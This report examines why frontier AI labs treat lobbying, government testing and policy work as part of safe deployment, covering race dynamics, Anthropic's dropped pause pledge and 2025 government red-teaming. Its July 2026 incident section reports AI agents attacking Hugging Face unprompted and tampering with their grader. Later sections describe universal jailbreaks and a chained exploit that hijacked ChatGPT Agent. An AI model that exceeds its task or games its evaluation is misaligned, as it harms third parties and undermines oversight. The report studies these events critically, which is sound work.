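# Why AI Labs Treat Work with Governments as Part of Safe Deployment

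## What does it mean for an AI company to work with governments?

AI companies advise governments, lobby them and sell to them, and governments test and regulate the companies' products. This report concerns the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers or labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some labs say they cannot release advanced systems responsibly unless governments take part. Critics answer that much of the labs' contact with governments is ordinary lobbying and should not count as a safety measure. The dispute is hard to judge because both sides often use "working with governments" for activities that have little in common.

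### Basic terms

Several labs describe their goal as artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but does not specify how to measure "most". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans". Anthropic's *Policy*, a page setting out the company's positions, does not use the abbreviation. It describes "powerful AI systems" that will surpass Nobel Prize winners in many fields and work on scientific problems for days or weeks at a time.

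With definitions this loose, people may never agree on when AGI arrived. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected a sudden jump and now regards the first AGI as one point in a longer development. If that is right, a lab cannot wait for a single moment to work with governments, because it has to consider how to release every model safely.

Under Executive Order 14434, US federal agencies now write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which causes confusion. According to guidance described in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, so it does not mean AGI.

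Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or inside the company that built it. The definition is broad because a model can do harm well before the public sees it. For example, it counts as deployment that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, only to a limited set of cyber defenders in 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

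### Six activities under one name

Policy engagement covers all of a company's dealings with public authorities over rules, testing, incidents and advice.

Giving advice is the oldest way for AI companies to work with governments. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about ethics, the workforce, and how to measure and forecast AI progress. Lehane (2025) sent OpenAI's proposals to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. The cover note allowed officials to reuse the text without attribution, as the government asked of every respondent. This is convenient for officials, but a reader of the finished plan may not be able to tell which ideas came from a company.

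Lobbying is paid contact with officials or legislators intended to influence a law, rule or decision. US law makes some of it public through registration. A lobbying firm files a separate form for each client, and Miller Strategies, a Texas firm, has filed one to lobby for OpenAI. Lobbying differs from advice in payment and purpose, though the content can be nearly the same. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of corporate influence, says OpenAI's policy requests include a federal law overriding state AI laws (preemption) and the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. A company can make such requests through a lobbyist or in a reply to a public consultation.

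AI companies sometimes lobby in favor of regulation. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports three state laws on frontier safety, in California, New York and Illinois. It also asks Congress to create a federal framework and, once that exists, to preempt state laws on the same risks. Whether OpenAI is asking for more regulation or less depends on how strict the federal framework turns out to be.

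A company can also let a government body test a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards, which is called pre-deployment testing when it happens before release. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers with good access may learn something the company did not know, whereas officials who receive advice learn what the company chooses to tell them.

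Some contact with governments is compulsory. Under Article 54 of the European Union's AI Act, a company from outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the European market, with an exception for some open-source models. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation ready for the authorities and answers their requests, but does not have to test anything. This gives a lab in San Francisco a regulatory presence in Europe, meaning staff, an office or a legal representative through which it deals with the authorities there.

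Labs also sell to governments. Anthropic offers Claude Gov to US national security customers, and it has built a pilot assistant for GOV.UK, the British government's website. Anthropic points out that government customers often set security and data-handling requirements that do not apply to consumer products. Those requirements may well make the government's version safer.

The last category is money for election campaigns, which in the United States often passes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Anthropic's role in this kind of funding is disputed. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group with ties to two super PACs, one Democratic and one Republican, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). It gave the same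 amount again in July. Anthropic states that both gifts were for public education and policy work and that the group cannot use them to influence any candidate's election. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), however, counts the first gift as part of the funding of one of two rival super PAC networks. The two accounts are compatible, because a restriction on one donor's money does not prevent a group from spending other donors' money on candidates.

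The rival network includes Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI calls that support personal and says the company itself has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, told CNN in an interview carried by KION that OpenAI wants to keep control of its political spending. He said it also avoids 501(c)(4) groups, nonprofits that can take part in politics without naming their donors, for that reason. Four months later, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) listed OpenAI among the industry's donors, but that passage combines companies, executives and investors in one total, so it does not establish that OpenAI itself paid anything. Still, the Los Angeles Times notes reports that OpenAI's policy chief helped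 conceive Leading the Future, which makes the separation between the company and its president less clear than OpenAI suggests.

Sales and campaign money fit the term "policy engagement" only loosely, because in a sale the government is a customer, and a gift to a super PAC involves no public authority. They belong in the list because both can affect how officials regulate the company, and because OpenAI classifies them as public policy.

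### How OpenAI and Anthropic present these activities

OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* has headings for methods, such as lobbying and memberships, while Anthropic arranges its page by subject, including transparency, energy and child safety, and mentions its methods along the way.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advising officials | Under "Direct lobbying and advocacy" | Policy proposals and economic research |
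| Lobbying | Under the same heading | No mention of lobbying; a list of laws the company has advocated |
| Access for testing | No heading of its own; covered in the separate policy agenda | Under transparency and safety testing |
| Legal representative | No heading | No mention |
| Selling to government | "Government partnerships" | Under the adoption of AI by democracies |
| Election money | A heading for political committees and 501(c)(4) groups | No mention; separate announcements of its gifts |

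Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes its work with governments in a way that helps outsiders see which activities are relevant to a particular release. OpenAI describes its lobbying as "providing policymakers with insight into AI and its societal impacts", which could equally describe advice. Its heading "Government partnerships" refers to helping public institutions adopt AI, though a newcomer might expect it to cover safety testing. Anthropic's page makes the testing easy to find, next to a call for laws that would require companies to publish their risk evaluations, but it doesn't mention that Anthropic employs lobbyists or had given $40 million to an advocacy group.

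### Four bodies and their powers

Four organisations come up constantly in this subject, and only one of them can compel a lab to do anything.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI, though its earlier agreements use the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing, which it does through voluntary agreements. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the center had no basis in statute when a House committee advanced a bill to provide one. An executive order of June 2, 2026 kept testing voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order lets developers give the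 government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and that it creates no licence or permit requirement.

The center is also small and unsettled. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing another outlet, reports a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, which has added to doubts about its independence. Some observers think the move could help, because closeness to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

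Congress could make testing compulsory. On November 10, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The bill went to committee just after the elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers. The form of any federal law is still undecided.

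The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work inside the British government's science and technology department. Its budget is about eight times that of CAISI, according to the Associated Press figures. The institute has no statutory power to demand a model or stop a release, so it too depends on agreements with the companies.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, and the Commission can fine the provider. Labs must comply with the Act, and they may use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they do. OpenAI and Anthropic both support the code.

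Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the summer of 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy. Axios (2023) noted that it did not plan to lobby. The Forum is a private body and has no authority over anyone outside its membership.

### From a charter to policy departments

The labs' political work grew quickly. OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported. In it, OpenAI promised to cooperate with policy institutions, but it also argued that policy and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient" and that the company had to lead in the technology itself. Clark testified to Congress the same month; he later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Formal lobbying followed in 2023, when Anthropic first registered. Axios found that Anthropic spent at least $50,000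 on lobbying in the third quarter of that year, while Meta spent $5.1 million. By 2026, OpenAI had a Global Affairs team with its own newsletter, and Anthropic had advisory councils on national security and economics, as well as formal agreements with the British and Australian governments. In April of that year, OpenAI filed its largest federal lobbying report so far, according to Revolving Door Project.

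Each of these activities has to be judged separately on whether it makes a release safer. A release becomes safer when a company finds a fault it would otherwise have missed, holds a model back, limits who can use it or adds a safeguard. Testing could lead directly to such a change in the weeks before launch. Advice and lobbying can do so only through a rule that somebody later writes and enforces, and the same effort can just as easily produce a weaker rule. Government contracts and campaign gifts affect model safety even less directly, if they do so at all. The central question is therefore which of these activities have changed what labs release and how they release it, and whether those changes made anyone safer.

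## Why do labs say that safe deployment needs government?

Labs give five main reasons for involving governments in the release of their models. People outside the company bear much of the risk and should have a say. A lab that slows down alone may fall behind rivals that do not. Officials need information about the models to regulate them. Some powers, such as ordering a company to stop, belong only to states. Finally, laws and public bodies change more slowly than AI models do. No single document sets out all five reasons, but they come up repeatedly in what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published since 2023. All five are reasons for governments to act, but they do not by themselves show that a lab's lobbying makes anyone safer.

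### Outsiders bear the risk

When a lab releases a model, it collects the revenue, but a hospital may be harmed if criminals use the model to break into its computers. The lab therefore has a reason to accept more risk than the public would. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that anyone trying to build AGI should face great scrutiny and that the public should have a say in major decisions. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) goes further, saying that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single lab should decide how fast AI advances.

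A government could deal with this problem without regulating releases by making labs pay for the harm they cause, since a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. But damages come after the harm, and no court could undo an epidemic that someone had used a model to start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants both regulation and liability. He argues that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary by a blogger who writes about AI risk.

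If the public should decide how fast AI develops, it may choose to go faster. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A lab that keeps arguing for slower progress after such an answer is relying on its own view of the danger. It has every right to do that, but it is then campaigning, not giving the public a say. An American president also cannot speak for the people in other countries who would share the risk.

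### One lab's restraint may achieve little

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its safeguards will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones, and that whether it keeps to them may depend on what those developers do. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asks for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

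A simple game between two labs, A and B, illustrates the problem. Each lab chooses either to be careful, holding a model back until its safeguards are ready, or to be fast. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, using invented numbers.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. Being fast therefore gets A 1 more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so game theorists call being fast the dominant strategy. In this prisoner's dilemma, both labs choose to be fast and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

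A government can change the result by punishing the fast choice. Being fast is worth exactly 1 extra point in either case, so any expected penalty above 1 makes being careful the better choice. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If regulators catch a fast lab 25% of the time, the fine must exceed 4, which is as much as a lone fast lab earns in the whole game. If they catch it 80% of the time, a fine just above 1.25 is enough.

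The game therefore supports both close inspection and heavy fines. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the rules the company proposed in June 2026, includes independent evaluation as well as civil penalties that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. Detection may still be difficult. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. If the chance of detection in the game fell to 5%, the fine would have to exceed 20.

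Fines are only one way to make cooperation more likely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all had ties to OpenAI at the time, describes responsible development as a collective action problem and lists five conditions that help labs cooperate. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Cooperation becomes easier if both labs gain more from being careful together (the 3), if a careful lab loses less when its rival cheats (the 0), if the cheat gains less (the 4), or if a race turns out worse for everyone (the 1). The fifth is trust that the other lab will cooperate. Companies can influence some of these conditions without any law, for instance by doing safety research together or opening their work to outside oversight.

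Trust matters most when a lab gains less by cheating. Suppose the lone fast lab gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a rushed release might damage its own business. Now A prefers to be careful if B is careful (3 against 2) and fast if B is fast (1 against 0). If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, being careful gives A an average of 3q and being fast gives 2q + (1 − q), so being careful is better once q is above one half. In this version, a government would only have to help each lab confirm what the other was doing, without punishing anyone. The New Indian Express describes a more elaborate model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one of four possible outcomes is called Trust, where both sides would rather pause but fear that the other will not.

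The labs often talk as if they were in this easier game. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. In a true prisoner's dilemma, that company would do better to race ahead while its rivals paused. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have also said that a slower pace might be better if developers could coordinate it. If they mean it, it is fair to ask what stops them from slowing down together. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) notes that four of the people apparently giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity, and she doubts that coordination among so few is as hard as people suppose.

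Labs also release models year after year, which gives them another way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each lab promises to be careful until the other cheats, and fast from then on. A lab that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If each round counts d times as much as the one before it, keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d), which means d must be at least one third. So cooperation can last without a regulator, provided that each lab can see what the other is doing and no single round decides the contest. The second condition fails if Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins, because there would be no later round in which to punish a cheat.

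Even labs that trust each other may need a government's permission to cooperate. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to slow down looks much like that. Lawfare argues that real and perceived antitrust uncertainty discourages labs from working together on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* calls the likely result a cartel that would benefit established companies. The objection is serious because an agreement to protect the public could contain the same terms as one to protect profits, so somebody outside the labs would have to decide which it was.

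Foreign competitors complicate this. If a government fines only lab A, A becomes careful while B stays fast, and A ends up with 0 and B with 4. This helps explain why labs want rules that bind all their competitors, and why Amodei wants to limit China's access to advanced chips while American companies slow down. The New Indian Express replies that in the Leuven model, a trailing country stops racing when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, and that taking away its chips does not have that effect. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about rules within one country than about international ones, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting domestically may be good.

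### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The race argument affected Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do at set danger levels. From 2023, the policy committed Anthropic to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

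Anthropic's explanation closely follows the table. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often failed to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the mood in Washington had shifted toward competitiveness, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with the company's summary, adds a lesson from earlier versions of the policy. He writes that with a rigid list of requirements, ones that matter very little can take up 95% of the effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list.

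Critics replied that the new version keeps the reporting and removes the part that could require sacrifices from Anthropic. Risk reports and outside reviewers produce useful information, but the company still makes the decision, and it now has more freedom to judge how much risk is acceptable. Defenders answered that the policy also describes what the whole industry would need to do, and that Anthropic has supported laws to require some of it.

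The game supports Anthropic only in part, because it assumes that a lab that is careful alone gets nothing. In reality, how much the lab loses depends on how far ahead it is and how long it waits. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. Two months later, Amodei said in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic evidently had room for some caution on its own. Its old pledge to pause may also have been a useful signal to other labs. If labs are in the easier game, each one needs to believe that the others will probably be careful, and a public promise to pause gives them a reason to believe it. By withdrawing the promise, Anthropic may have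 made coordination a little harder at the same time as it was asking for more of it.

### Officials cannot see what labs see

A lab knows before anyone else how large a training run is, what the tests showed and what went wrong. OpenAI argued in 2023 that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain size. In its 2026 blueprint, it calls for public institutions that can evaluate frontier models and give policymakers reliable information. Lehane admits that frontier labs currently make most of their own rules for managing risks.

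Amodei accepts an old objection to regulation, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often know too little to make complicated trade-offs well. He therefore argues for starting with transparency. Companies would disclose their safety procedures, tests and any serious incidents, and lawmakers could later use that evidence to write rules for the risks that turned out to be real.

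Hardly anyone disputes that labs know things officials do not, though this supports less than labs sometimes suggest. It justifies requiring labs to hand over test results or give inspectors access to a model, but it gives officials no reason to adopt a lab's opinion about which law to pass. If anything, officials should be more careful with that opinion, because they depend on the same lab for the facts they would need to check it.

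Disclosure requirements can also fail. The blogger thezvi finds the risk reports published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of Google's, informative, alarming and at times embarrassing for the companies. But thezvi doubts that a law could define such reports in a way that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game, and notes that Anthropic itself complied with California's law by writing a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A duty to publish therefore does little unless someone with enough access can compare the report with what the company does.

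### Some powers belong only to states

A lab can refuse a suspicious customer, but it cannot get a search warrant, find out what the same person asked a rival's model, or make another company withdraw a product. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals include tasks that would be difficult for any lab, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks, and stockpiling protective equipment. Amodei also wants law enforcement and intelligence agencies in different countries to cooperate more closely to stop terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI.

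In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to airplanes and asks for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release. Governments already had some of this power. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and selectively releasing them, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found it had similar capabilities.

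These cases confirm that a state can do what a company cannot, even without any of the laws that labs have asked for. Amodei would give the government a broader power, but confine it to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and add protections against political favoritism. Those limits could matter as much to a lab that has just had models held back under unclear rules as the power itself does to the public. Amodei also wants limits because he fears that powerful AI could become a tool of autocracy. He concludes in the same essay that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of it.

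A government with the legal power to stop a release may still lack the ability to use it well. CAISI, the US testing center, is small and has no permanent leader. If a government cannot tell which models are dangerous, it may hold back a safe one, or approve a dangerous one and make customers think it is safe.

### Institutions need time

In 2023 OpenAI planned to release increasingly powerful models one after another so that people, companies and lawmakers could adjust while the stakes were relatively low. It argued that a gradual transition would give policymakers time to understand the technology and regulate it. Three years later Amodei compared Congress to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. He estimated that even the promising policy steps of early 2026 were at least a year behind AI's progress.

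OpenAI and Amodei would give institutions time in different ways. OpenAI would release models step by step, which gives the public experience with AI but does not slow development. Each release also earns money that a lab can spend on the next model. Amodei wants labs to slow the improvement of the models themselves. He writes in September that this would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He believes that an extra year or two of research before models become critically capable could now greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits.

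One objection is that labs themselves cause the shortage of time. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Some responded, according to The AI Daily Brief, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that labs could in theory stop themselves. The usual answer is that a lab that stopped alone would be overtaken, so the case for more time depends heavily on this race argument. If the argument is weaker than labs say, they could give institutions more time without waiting for a law.

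Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi accepts that rivals sometimes copy Anthropic's practices but thinks even the best of these practices are badly inadequate, so spreading them does not justify speeding up the field. They disagree about how dangerous the next few models will be and how well current safety methods work, and a new law would not settle either question.

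### From transparency to blocking releases

Labs were already asking for strong regulation in 2023, at least in general terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that year that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain scale and revoke licenses when needed. According to The American Conservative, Amodei also told the Senate that year that the country needed regulatory control over AI development and a system of testing and auditing.

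Anthropic then focused on more modest laws. In 2025 it supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require companies to disclose their safety practices. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei still considered transparency legislation the right place to start. By June he had changed his mind. That month, Anthropic said that transparency alone was no longer enough and called for independent evaluation and legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Its proposals would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

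Amodei gives two explanations for the delay that do not quite match. In one part of the essay, he says strict rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a bad law might have missed the real ones. Elsewhere, he says safety advocates asked for transparency because it felt like all that was possible. The first explanation implies that Anthropic thought transparency was the right policy at the time, while the second implies that it wanted more and settled for what it could get. Both may be partly true. The difference matters to anyone using the company's public positions to judge how dangerous it believes its models are.

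Amodei says the evidence changed in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws convinced him that AI models had become strategically important to whole countries. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) records that OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. In September Lehane asked for mandatory national rules and announced OpenAI's support for four California bills. He said the company had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He wants required testing, incident reports and common standards for slowing down, but unlike Anthropic, he does not ask for the government to have the power to block a particular release.

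Commercial interest may also explain the labs' position. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Anthropic filed a draft for its stock market listing in the same month as the June essay. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. None of this proves that the arguments are wrong, since a company can profit from a good rule. But it would be unwise to treat a lab's change of position as independent evidence that the danger has grown.

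### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased model, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents also tried to interfere with the system that graded their work.

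Amodei gives this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. He accepts that the attack hurt nobody and caused little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation to support this. He also does not treat the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

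Anthropic proposed mandatory testing a month before the incident, so the incident cannot explain why labs began to ask for it. It mainly drew attention to what happens inside a lab before a release. The agents did their damage during a test, so a rule that applied only to public releases would have come too late. Lehane now wants labs to monitor their models during development and to notify any organization whose protected systems a model breaks into. Amodei's principles of November 2026, which Hot Air lists in an article hostile to them, would require a risk assessment before training or internal use and would let the government block either. These rules would intrude much further into a company's work than a check before launch.

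The incident also changed the politics. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, the writer Jasmine Sun said that fears about groups of misbehaving agents had merged with public anger over data centers. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support for Amodei's September essay within days. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this committed them to little. The only thing Anthropic promised to do alone was let outside evaluators work inside the company, while slowing down still depended on others.

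It is less clear that the incident shows a need for government. OpenAI could have contained its agents better without a new law, and it had strong reasons to. But Hugging Face had no part in the test and had no way to know how carefully OpenAI was running it. The incident makes a good case for requiring labs to contain their tests and report accidents to those affected, but a weaker one for letting officials decide which models a company may train.

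### Three claims that labs run together

Labs tend to argue that because governments must be able to act, labs must engage with them, and that their own lobbying is therefore a safety measure. Neither conclusion follows from the claim before it without further support.

Together, the five reasons make a fair case that governments must be able to act. But they mostly describe what companies cannot or will not do by themselves, which does not show that a government would do better. The case also depends on officials using their powers competently and without favoritism, and on courts or agreements between companies not being enough. The restrictions of summer 2026 give some support to both sides. Officials acted quickly on models they considered dangerous, but with few published rules, so outsiders could not easily judge whether their decisions were right.

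Labs must engage only if governments cannot get what they need without them. This is largely true for now in the United States and Britain, because the testing bodies rely on voluntary agreements, which a lab could decline. A law requiring access would make a lab's goodwill less important, but inspectors would still need its staff to explain how a system works. This engagement consists of opening models to testers, reporting incidents and answering questions truthfully, all of which a lab could do without employing lobbyists.

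Labs that count lobbying as a safety measure have to show that it leads to safer laws than lawmakers would have passed without it. Karpf doubts that it does. He argues that Amodei consistently favors regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. The American Conservative similarly complains that heavy rules will crush small companies. That complaint does not fit Anthropic's June proposal very well, since it exempts any developer without large revenues or research spending. Karpf's point is harder to answer, because rules can be cheap for Anthropic and expensive for OpenAI or xAI even if no small company has to follow them. Such rules could still make the public safer, but his argument is a reason to check them closely.

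In his November essay, Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He is surely right, and his reason also applies to lobbying. If commercial pressure can distort a company's decision about when to release a model, it can also distort its advice about which laws to pass. Opponents can answer lobbying before a legislature votes, a safeguard that private release decisions lack, but only if they know what the company asked for. Much of what lobbyists tell officials never becomes public.

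Lobbying also works slowly, since a law that takes effect next year does nothing about a model released this month. A lab can claim credit for a law only after the law has changed some lab's behavior, and the claim would be most convincing if the law also burdened the company that lobbied for it.

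## What do governments add to the safety of a release?

Joint testing is the labs' best evidence that working with governments makes releases safer. In 2025 two government bodies, CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK, found serious weaknesses in products from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies fixed them. It is less certain that these tests changed what either company released or when. The US government used export controls in the clearest case of a government changing a release, in June 2026.

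### How a government test works

A test starts with an agreement between the company and the institute. The American center, then called the AI Safety Institute, reached its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST, its parent agency, said the center would give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Agreements from May 2026 cover evaluations before and after release as well as joint research. They also support testing in classified settings, and NIST says evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

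The company then gives the testers access. They often need a version with few or no safeguards to find out what the model can do, because otherwise they could not tell whether it was unable to do something or refusing to. To find out how well the safeguards work, they test the protected version for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around the safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Testers need both results to judge a release, because a jailbreak matters little if the underlying model can do nothing dangerous.

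Government testers get far more help than a real attacker would. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving them early versions of its safeguards, internal documents about known weaknesses, and live scores from the filters they were trying to defeat. OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access and stopped banning the testers' accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) notes that some of the failures this uncovered would be much harder for attackers to reach without such access. The number of weaknesses in a test report may therefore overstate the immediate danger to the public, though a method that takes an expert weeks to find can spread quickly afterwards.

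The time governments get to work on a model varies. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2026) sets a voluntary access period of up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. A month is enough to measure what a model can do, but it leaves little time for the repeated rounds of attack and repair that took all summer in 2025. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can achieve more than single evaluations before a launch.

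When testing ends, the testers report their findings to the developer. Neither institute can veto a launch, so the developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model.

### What the institutes found in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day, September 12, 2025.

| | OpenAI with CAISI | OpenAI with UK AISI | Anthropic with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested system** | ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
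| **Timing** | Early access, then attacks on the released product | May to August, across both launches | Before and after deployment |
| **Findings** | Two new security vulnerabilities | More than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports | Several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses |
| **Response** | Fixed within one business day | Product fixes, better enforcement, more training for the filters | Patches and a redesign of the safeguards |

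The work on ChatGPT Agent is the best evidence that government testers can find what a company has missed. CAISI's experts at first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker. But when they combined them with a way of manipulating the AI itself, the attack succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI had already launched the product, so its own checks had missed the problem, and the test could not make the launch safer. The test still helped users by shortening the time they were exposed.

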